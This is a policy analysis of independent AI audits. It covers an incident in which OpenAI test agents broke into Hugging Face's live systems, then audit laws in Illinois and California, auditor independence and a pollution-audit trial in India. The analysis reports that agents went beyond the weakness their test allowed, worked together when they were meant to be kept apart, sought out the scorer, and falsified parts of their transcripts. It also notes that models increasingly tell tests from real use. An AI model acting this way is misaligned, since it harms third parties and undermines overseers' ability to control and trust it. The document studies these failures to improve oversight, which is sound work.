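Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on the omission. She also notes that the report has no code snippets and leaves out messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August, although it quotes a short note that an agent left in May. Hugging Face's report does include code and evidence from its systems.

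The prompt is the most important of these omissions. If it had encouraged agents to get the flag by any means, the test's designers would bear more of the blame. METR partly fills this gap by reporting that the instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. That is strong evidence that the agents were not simply doing as they were told, but readers can't tell from a summary how clear or prominent the warning was.

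OpenAI has legitimate reasons to withhold some material. Details of an unfixed weakness would help criminals, and an organisation whose account the agents misused may not want publicity (OpenAI calls one such company "Organization 1"). These reasons usually matter less over time, because much less needs protecting once the software's maker has fixed the weakness and customers have installed the fix.

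Trade secrets stay sensitive for longer. A competitor could learn something useful from how OpenAI trained its research model or how much computing it allowed each agent. But a company can describe almost any internal number as commercially sensitive, so this reason for redaction needs more scrutiny. Letting a regulator or a second group of researchers read the unredacted report would address most of the concern without revealing anything to competitors.

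### How the account changed

OpenAI has added dated notes to the announcement in which it first disclosed its role. On July 21, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that the model would be released. A week later, it added that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that changes like this don't show that public reporting failed, and that changing claims silently would be the real failure. This is right, because if companies are criticised for every correction, they will wait longer before publishing anything.

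OpenAI's notes mostly add facts without withdrawing earlier claims. The original text still includes the claim that "all evidence" suggested the models were focused on finding a solution to the test. The August 26 note links to OpenAI's later findings but doesn't mention that METR had reached a different view of the motive. Fortune repeated the original explanation in July and published Forlini's report of METR's version four weeks later. A legislator's briefing written between those two articles would probably contain the original explanation. A better correction would quote the earlier claim, state what has replaced it and explain why.

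Exact wording matters in these statements too. OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved is consistent with its August report, but a reader could easily miss that another model from Astra's family was involved on July 19.

### Whether anyone else could check

Outside researchers cannot repeat METR's analysis, because OpenAI has not released the transcripts and has closed off access to the main model. The best remaining check is to compare accounts from organisations that have their own records. Hugging Face's own server logs show that the attack ended on July 13, as do OpenAI's records and METR's transcripts. Hugging Face's investigation had also found two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. The two companies are very unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

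METR and OpenAI both worked from OpenAI's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between sources that used separate records. News reports based on either account add no evidence about what happened.

OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike and says its outside advisers helped "validate key findings". It doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike validated. It says it retained the firm to assist its lawyers, and work done for lawyers often stays confidential. CrowdStrike may have checked OpenAI's account thoroughly, but its involvement gives readers more reason to trust a particular claim only if they know CrowdStrike examined that claim.

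### Why incident counts cannot rank developers

California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. That may be alarming, but the number means little without the total number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be one in every 1,250 runs if OpenAI had carried out 100,000, and one in every 1.25 million if it had carried out 100 million.

Even published percentages can be confusing if the denominator isn't clear. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 (58%) of the roughly 1,200 agents that ever used the board took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, those 700 would be 3.5%. All of these figures could be correct. The highest one describes what agents did after hours of contact with others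 that were already cheating, so it is a poor guide to what an agent would do by itself.

The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to just under 15%. This isn't the rate at which a released model would misbehave for customers, because testers choose difficult hacking tasks and may switch off safeguards, while most customers ask for something quite different and use a model with its safeguards on. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that changing only the instructions and software can change the rate of attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold.

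The interval may also be too narrow, because it assumes the runs are independent. If several of the ten had the same cause, such as one badly designed task, the institute would have found fewer than ten separate problems.

Incident counts alone don't establish which developer is safest. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, lists 44 incidents across several companies, but ranking companies from a list like that would be misleading. Suppose developer A reports 80 incidents in 10 million runs and developer B reports 6 in 100,000. B's reported rate is more than seven times as high (6 per 100,000 runs, against 0.8). But if A searched only a tenth of its transcripts, B searched all of its own, and A's unsearched transcripts are similar to the rest, then A's true rate is 8 per 100,000, which is higher than B's.

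Developers may also define incidents differently, and a simple count can give the attack on Hugging Face the same weight as an agent that opened a forbidden web page. Ranking developers by their counts would reward those that test less and look less carefully for problems. Counts are more useful for tracking one developer over time, provided it keeps the same definition and searches its transcripts the same way. A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible, even without a denominator.

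### Grading the main claims about July

The table grades the main public claims about the July attack as well supported, single-source or unknown. A claim is well supported when organisations with separate records agree on it, or when outsiders have examined a large amount of original evidence for it and the company accepts their finding. It is single-source when it depends on one organisation's records or analysis, however many publications have repeated it. It is unknown when nobody has published evidence that could settle it.

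| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13 | Well supported | Both companies' records agree, down to the stolen credentials |
| Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart worked together | Well supported | METR examined tens of thousands of their messages, and OpenAI agrees |
| About 700 agents took part | Single-source | METR's AI search produced the figure, and it includes agents that only helped prepare, such as by looking for exposed credentials |
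| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Single-source | METR's analysis supports this, but OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions |
| Agents falsified parts of their transcripts | Single-source | METR found at least 96 cases, but OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | Single-source | METR and OpenAI agree, but both used AI to search OpenAI's records |
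| OpenAI's staff let the June run continue after an alert | Single-source | Only OpenAI has described this, though a company has little reason to invent a fact that embarrasses it |
| The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data | Single-source | OpenAI has not published outside confirmation |
| OpenAI's product safeguards would have caught the attack | Single-source | OpenAI's tests were preliminary; METR thinks filters would probably have blocked many actions but did not test this |
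| Training caused the agents' behaviour | Unknown | OpenAI found similar behaviour increasing during training, but has not published an experiment that isolates the cause |
| Why many agents stopped early on July 12 | Unknown | METR could not find out |
| How often OpenAI's agents exceed the limits of their tests | Unknown | There is no agreed definition and no published total of runs |

A claim with only one source can still be well supported. The evidence that agents falsified transcripts is quite strong, because METR could compare what an agent had asked for with the recorded result. How much falsification METR missed is still uncertain.

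The claim about motive is less secure, even though METR's explanation is the best available. METR had its analysis agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The analysis agents judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 and solutions or other agents' records to be the main motive for roughly 30. Sampling error alone is unlikely to reverse that order, but a biased classifier could, and METR didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail. Agents that joined at other times may also have had different reasons. Researchers could test METR's explanation with a resampling experiment in which they told the research model how the scorer really worked, but OpenAI would first have to unlock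 the model.

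## Writing a requirement for independent audits

METR could study OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI helped decide what it could ask. A law requiring audits can take those choices away from the company. Illinois was the first US state to pass one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The act requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. California regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one, and Congress had not enacted an audit requirement by early December.

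### What the auditor checks

The most important choice for a drafter is what the audit must check. An audit can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, whether it met a standard set by the state, or whether the model itself is safe. Each kind of audit needs different evidence and can miss different problems.

Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will check every sandbox for internet connections before a hacking test. An auditor would list promises like this one, get a complete list of the year's tests and pick some at random. If staff had done the check before all of 60 randomly chosen tests, the auditor could be 95% confident that they had skipped it for fewer than 5% of the year's tests. The auditor would also have to compare the paperwork with system logs and interview staff, because a completed form doesn't prove that anyone did the check.

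Accounting firms already know how to check whether a company has followed its own framework, and they can start without any agreement on how dangerous a model is. The weakness of this kind of audit is that the company writes its own promises. It could pass by promising very little, or by using a phrase like "appropriate isolation" that is too vague for an auditor to find a breach. Fines for breaking a framework strengthen this temptation, since a company that promises more has more ways to fail. Critics who dismiss audits as box-ticking are mostly right about these audits if the law sets no standard for the promises.

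A state standard fixes part of that problem. The state could require, for example, that staff be able to stop every test within 15 minutes of an alert. The auditor would then need to check the records and see the controls working, perhaps by setting off an unannounced alert and timing the response. Every company would face the same test, so the results would be comparable. Governor Newsom argued for state standards in November, saying that leaving regulation to the companies was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026).

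Even a good standard covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A rule that bans open internet connections, for example, would miss an offline sandbox that a capable agent can break out of. Detailed standards are easier to audit but go out of date sooner, while general ones such as "contain the model effectively" last longer but leave the auditor to decide what they mean.

An audit of the model's safety seems to be what the public wants, but it is the hardest kind of audit to do. The auditor needs access to the model with and without its safeguards, its chain of thought, a lot of computing power, and people who can design good tests. The auditor also needs a definition of "safe enough", and there is no agreed definition.

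Rare behaviour is a particular problem. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction r of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n test runs reveal nothing is:

(1 − r)^n

Anthropic's July review found that Claude had broken into real systems in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, an auditor who ran 3,000 tests would have an 88% chance of seeing no break-ins. The auditor would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance that at least one break-in occurred, and someone would still have to notice it. These figures also assume that the model behaves the same under audit, which is doubtful because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A later update, or new software around the model, could make the audit's results outdated.

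Ajeya Cotra argues that the science is too immature for much of the current talk of "verifying". This argument applies mainly to this last type of audit, and much less to checking whether a sandbox was isolated, whether anyone read the alerts, or whether staff could stop a run. A law could make those checks compulsory now. It could also require auditors to publish the results of model tests as evidence, without setting a pass mark.

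Whatever a law requires, the auditor should specify in the signed statement what they checked. "The company followed its framework in 2028", "the company met the state's containment standard on March 1" and "we saw no attacks in 3,000 runs of this version" are very different claims, but a company could advertise any of them as "independently audited for safety".

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has mainly chosen to have companies audited against their own frameworks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines compliance with Section 10, which requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The act sets almost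 no minimum for what a company must do about any of these subjects.

Section 10 also requires a company to publish a report on each new model it deploys and to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It prohibits misleading statements about these risks. The auditor can therefore check some duties that the company didn't write for itself, though these mostly concern disclosure.

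Each audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, a phrase the act doesn't define
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given responsibility and real authority to senior staff
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
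- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part, because it lets the auditor criticise how a company is run. An auditor could point out that the employees watching a test had no authority to stop it, even if the framework never promised them that authority.

The audit covers only Section 10, but the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15. The auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, but the act doesn't require a check that the company reported every incident it should have. This omission is hard to explain because Illinois would require more of a federal audit on this point. The act lets companies comply with a federal law instead only if that law requires audits of incident reporting,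 among other things. Legislators could fix this by adding Section 15 to the audit.

The bill had unusually broad support. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from audit requirements, write in The Korea Times that Anthropic and OpenAI backed it. Amendments clarified what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Industry support is consistent with a law that lets companies choose most of what they will be audited against, though that support doesn't make the law weak.

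Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the audit duty. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could arguably hire its first auditor late in 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029.

### Why California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

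California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 originally contained a milder requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed it before the bill passed in 2025.

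California legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the State Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. CalMatters describes the resulting law as a compromise that requires transparency without giving the state regulatory control. Illinois, which used much of SB 53's wording, then adopted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have.

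The two laws Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 provide for independent AI auditors but do not require companies to use them. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028, a deadline that a later executive order moved up to May 1, 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require any company to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework".

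An earlier version would have done more to define what auditors look for. According to the California State Assembly, it would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on California's legal requirements, as well as advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The final version has no commission and deals mostly with which auditors qualify.

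AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. These auditors must register with the state from January 1, 2029, according to Mondaq. Each audit report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how to fix any deficiencies. It must also include a signed compliance statement. Newsom's September order moved the registry up to 2027, although Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline.

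A developer might still volunteer for an audit to protect itself in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place in accordance with an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq acknowledges that this phrase is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording mentions only that the audit was performed, not its result, so a judge may have to decide how much credit a company deserves for commissioning an audit that it failed.

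### The November plan for compulsory verification

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency published on November 16, proposes making California's voluntary system compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News. Licensed organizations would turn the standards into tests and would need access to the models, so the audits would go well beyond checking whether a company kept its promises.

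The hardest work still ahead under the plan is writing the standards and deciding how much of them the legislature should put in the statute. A statute is hard to change when models improve, but an agency with too much freedom could impose costly rules that legislators never considered. The legislature could reasonably specify the subjects the standards must cover, such as containment, monitoring and the ability to stop a model, and let the agency update the technical requirements each year.

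The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health, though its coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later, CalMatters reports. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, which doesn't amount to endorsing every recommendation.

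### Federal bills, the EU code and the White House accord

In July, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed a draft bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits before deploying them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident*. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security. The article doesn't name the bill, which may be the FRONTIER Act that Lori Trahan is now reworking.

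If the bill defines "security" as protecting a company's models from theft, a security audit might not cover whether the company can contain its own agents. To close that gap, the bill's definitions would need to include attacks that start inside the company.

Senator Mark Warner proposed instead that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before public release. The agency has deep expertise in hacking and can handle classified information, which private auditors usually can't. But it also carries out its own cyber operations, so it might have reasons to keep secret what it learns about a model's abilities.

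The European Union's code of practice focuses on the model. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through this process. They can also skip them if they search early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of evaluators reduces scrutiny when more companies need it.

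A company that doesn't sign still has to evaluate its models under the EU's AI Act and can show compliance in other ways. The act also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a fallback that the Illinois law lacks.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies entirely on the companies that signed it, because the government has no legal means of enforcing it if they miss a deadline. The deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. The auditor may then help write the standards it will later apply, or begin work without any.

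| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would developers have to be audited? | What the auditor checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | Yes, large developers from 2028 | Mainly the developer's own framework, plus disclosure duties | Every year |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No; legislators removed audits planned for 2030 | Nothing | Never |
| California, SB 813 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Risks posed by an AI system | When a company chooses |
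| California, AB 1405 | Enacted; auditors must register from 2029 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | When a company chooses or another law requires it |
| California, November recommendations | Not law | Yes | State standards, including through tests of the model | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| House security-audit bill | Not enacted | Yes, developers of the most powerful models | Security | Before deployment |
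| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty | Signatories agree to outside evaluation, with exceptions | The model's systemic risks | Before release, with later updates |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signatories agreed to hire an auditor | Internal controls | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

### Which developers to cover, and the cost

Illinois's audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same thresholds for computing and annual revenue ($500 million) as in SB 53. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, the requirement exempts universities and small companies, but it also exempts a company that raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model before its revenue reaches $500 million. Such a company could run the same dangerous tests as its larger competitors.

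Accounts of the November recommendations differ on which companies they cover. Random Lengths News refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. Thousands of companies build AI products, but only a handful train frontier models, so a drafter who takes the first phrase literally could require a small business that makes a scheduling app to pay for an audit of catastrophic risk.

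The usual objection to wider coverage is cost. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) cites the $400,000 in computing credits that METR used in its OpenAI inquiry. That figure excludes staff time and relates to an investigation of one incident, so a full audit could cost several times as much. Even a $4 million audit would take only 0.8% of the revenue of the smallest company Illinois covers, and a far smaller share from the largest, but it could ruin a startup with revenue of $5 million.

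The audit fee may not be the largest expense. Engineers must spend time answering the auditor's questions, and delaying a major release by a month could cost a company far more than the audit. These costs are a good reason to keep routine audits separate from release dates and to let one audit serve several states. SB 813 already directs the state to accept earlier reports and audits where they meet its requirements.

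States have to pay for oversight too. Illinois will charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering its law. According to CalMatters, California's panel suggests adding a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If auditors could use that service, they would depend less on computing supplied by the companies they examine.

An audit requirement should also cover the contractors that build and run tests, since Irregular's test environments were involved in both the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Illinois's required assessment of internal controls extends to contractors, but the act doesn't directly oblige a contractor to give the auditor access to its systems. Developers would have to secure that access in their contracts, and a law could require them to do so.

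### When the audit takes place

An annual audit is predictable and fairly cheap, but the findings can be a year old by the time anyone acts on them. A company might train and retire a model between two audits. Auditors can still examine the model's records if the company kept them, but it will be too late to prevent anything the model did.

Requiring an audit before release gives the auditor more influence, because the company wants to start selling. It also pressures the auditor to finish quickly, and it does not cover models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI never planned to release the main research model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so such a requirement would not have applied to it.

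California's panel recommends verification throughout development, which would cover internal models. This is the most expensive option, and a poorly written law could require auditors to approve thousands of minor changes. A law could instead require an annual audit of the whole company and extra checks at a few points where the danger rises, such as the first hacking tests of a more capable model or the restart of tests after a serious incident. The extra checks could be short if they covered only containment and the ability to stop the model.

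### Access and trade secrets

An auditor who sees only published documents can do little more than check the text for errors. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 supported outside evaluation partly because companies don't always volunteer information about their safety practices and testing. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) adds that companies may be reluctant to share the data such evaluations need.

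Illinois gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. In a framework audit, this should include test records and logs. It is less certain that auditors can run the model, because a company could argue that they don't need it to check whether staff followed procedures. Legislators who want auditors to test models should write that into the law, and should specify access with safeguards off.

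Companies worry, with some reason, that auditors will leak secrets. An auditor's laptop holding details of an unreleased model and the unfixed weaknesses in its sandbox would be valuable to criminals, competitors and foreign governments. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the developers' premises, sign confidentiality agreements, and accept limits on taking notes and on copying or removing material.

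These protections can go too far. An auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it months later. The protections could also conflict with AB 1405, which requires registered auditors in California to retain their reports and supporting documentation for ten years. If a firm audits one company for both states, Illinois could let the company stop the firm from keeping records that California requires it to keep. One solution would be to store the auditor's working papers on a secure system at the company, sealed so that the company can't alter them and available to regulators if there is a dispute.

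### Who gets the findings, and what follows a bad one

In Illinois, the company receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

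The act allows the same redactions when state officials ask for the report. It also exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain one, but nothing in the audit provisions entitles the state to one. Regulators should get the unredacted findings, as California's panel recommends, and the public can have a redacted version. An official who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

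The Illinois act also has no procedure for an auditor who discovers something urgent. If an auditor finds that agents are escaping their sandboxes and the company won't stop them, the act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state, and a confidentiality agreement could discourage it from doing so. US securities law has a rule for a similar problem in company accounts. If an auditor reports a serious illegal act and the board doesn't respond properly, the Securities and Exchange Commission must be notified. An AI law could require auditors to notify the state directly of any immediate danger, and protect them from being sued for doing so.

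In Illinois, a bad audit report has no automatic consequences. The company doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, fix a deviation by a certain date or delay a release. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for coverage. The public report may do more than these penalties to change behaviour, especially if customers, insurers or investors read it.

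If every deviation led to an automatic fine, companies would fight over each sentence of the draft and tell auditors as little as possible. A better rule would give a company a deadline to correct ordinary failures, have the auditor check the correction, and reserve penalties for companies that conceal problems or leave them unfixed. After a serious containment failure, the law could bar the company from running the affected type of test until an auditor confirms the repair. This would be much less drastic than shutting down a product that millions of people use.

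### Conflict with federal policy

A state that requires audits may have to defend its law against the federal government. According to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026), President Trump ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider federal effort to remove obstacles to American AI development, including legislative recommendations from March 2026. Despite these efforts, states have continued to pass AI laws.

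An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that an audit requirement conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass a law overriding it. Until one of those happens, a company that ignored Illinois's requirement because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

The practical complaint about state laws is more persuasive than the legal one. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, under which a company could pay several auditors to examine the same sandboxes against slightly different rules. Illinois offers a partial solution. Like SB 53, its act lets companies comply with a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits. If other states copied this clause, a single federal audit could satisfy all of them,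 provided it was rigorous enough.

The White House accord makes it harder to argue that outside audits themselves conflict with federal policy, since its signatories agreed to hire external auditors. The dispute is mainly over whether audits should be compulsory and whether states may require them. The accord probably wouldn't count as a substitute under the Illinois act, because it doesn't legally require anyone to be audited.

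## Choosing auditors and keeping them independent

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor, but its law sets few requirements for who qualifies. James and Chase Malackowski write in The Korea Times that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant competence and share no financial interest with the developer. Illinois doesn't license these auditors and has no board to discipline them. The Malackowskis, who run an AI assurance company, conclude that the law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet.

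### Who could do the work

Accounting firms are the obvious candidates for checking whether a company followed its own safety framework. They know how to sample records, document evidence and sign an opinion that others can challenge. They also work under established rules on independence, ethics and quality control, according to CalCPA's *Leading the Charge on Climate Disclosure Assurance*, though CalCPA is a trade body arguing for accountants in a different field. Accounting firms are weaker on frontier AI. They can hire technical experts, but the Malackowskis expect that fitting that expertise into a standard audit will be harder. For example, an accountant could confirm that an employee reviewed an alert within ten minutes without realising that the employee had misunderstood it.

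Specialist evaluators such as METR understand how agents behave, but they mostly test models, which is a different job from certifying that a company has complied with a rule. The 2024 post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not auditing. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked some of the access it needed.

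METR also has close ties to the companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The Malackowskis argue that the Illinois law rules out evaluators who have research relationships with the companies they would audit. That seems too strong, because the rule they describe covers financial interests, and a research partnership doesn't have to involve one. It is less clear whether free computing power from a developer counts as a financial interest.

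Security firms are probably the best qualified to audit containment. They can inspect a network, try to break out of a sandbox and check whether the developer notices. They have less experience judging how a model tends to behave, and a firm that hopes to sell the developer other services has a reason not to upset it.

Government bodies don't depend on AI developers for income. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing. The companies had no say in who tested their products and no chance to prepare. But the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical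 significance or for comparing the products. Covert tests of public products also can't cover unreleased models or a company's sandboxes, which officials can examine only with legal authority or the company's permission.

All these organisations would recruit from a small group of experts. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Its list of contributors shows how easily people move around the field. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. These moves are not improper, but an auditor could easily have a former colleague at the company under audit, or go on to work there.

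A joint team could fill many of the gaps, with an accounting firm in charge and evaluators and security specialists doing the technical work. The law's conflict-of-interest rules would then need to cover every member, because the lead auditor would rely on the specialists for much of the evidence needed to sign off.

### How auditors come to depend on developers

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one whose findings it dislikes. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Shopping for auditors can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. If five auditors disagree about how strict to be, and each company hires the most lenient, the public will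 see only lenient audits.

Auditors can become dependent on AI companies without taking a fee. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies. But it uses free computing credits from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company could disrupt much of METR's other work by withdrawing them. METR also needs companies to give it access. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR wrote that its concern about discouraging future invitations had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

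Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard similar worries from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying to keep their access. METR was still willing to publish an explanation of the agents' motive that differed from OpenAI's. The pressure to keep access may do more harm earlier, when an evaluator decides which questions to propose and whether to argue for access the company is reluctant to give.

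An evaluator with no existing relationship with an AI company may not get access to its models. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio wrote that the organisation wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but that without a government mandate it was up to each company to arrange this.

### Evidence from pollution audits in India

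The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from a trial of factory pollution audits. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the two-year randomised trial, which they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

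Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed specified technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

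The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically within two weeks.
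- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the plants with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator, polluted less.

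Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under the old and new systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Their qualifications were the same under both, but their reporting changed with who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. This is a serious problem for any AI law that relies mainly on screening auditors for admission. California's AB 1405 resembles Gujarat's old system more closely than its new one.

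| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed price | The company |
| Who may audit | Certified teams with specified degrees | The same | Registered auditors |
| How officials learn of bad work | Little oversight | Random repeat readings | Investigation of alleged violations |
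| Consequence for the auditor | Possible loss of certification | The same, plus lower pay for inaccuracy in the second year | Removal from the registry and possible legal action |

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings do little if a plant can still choose an auditor known to be lenient, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much when the fee is too low to pay for the work.

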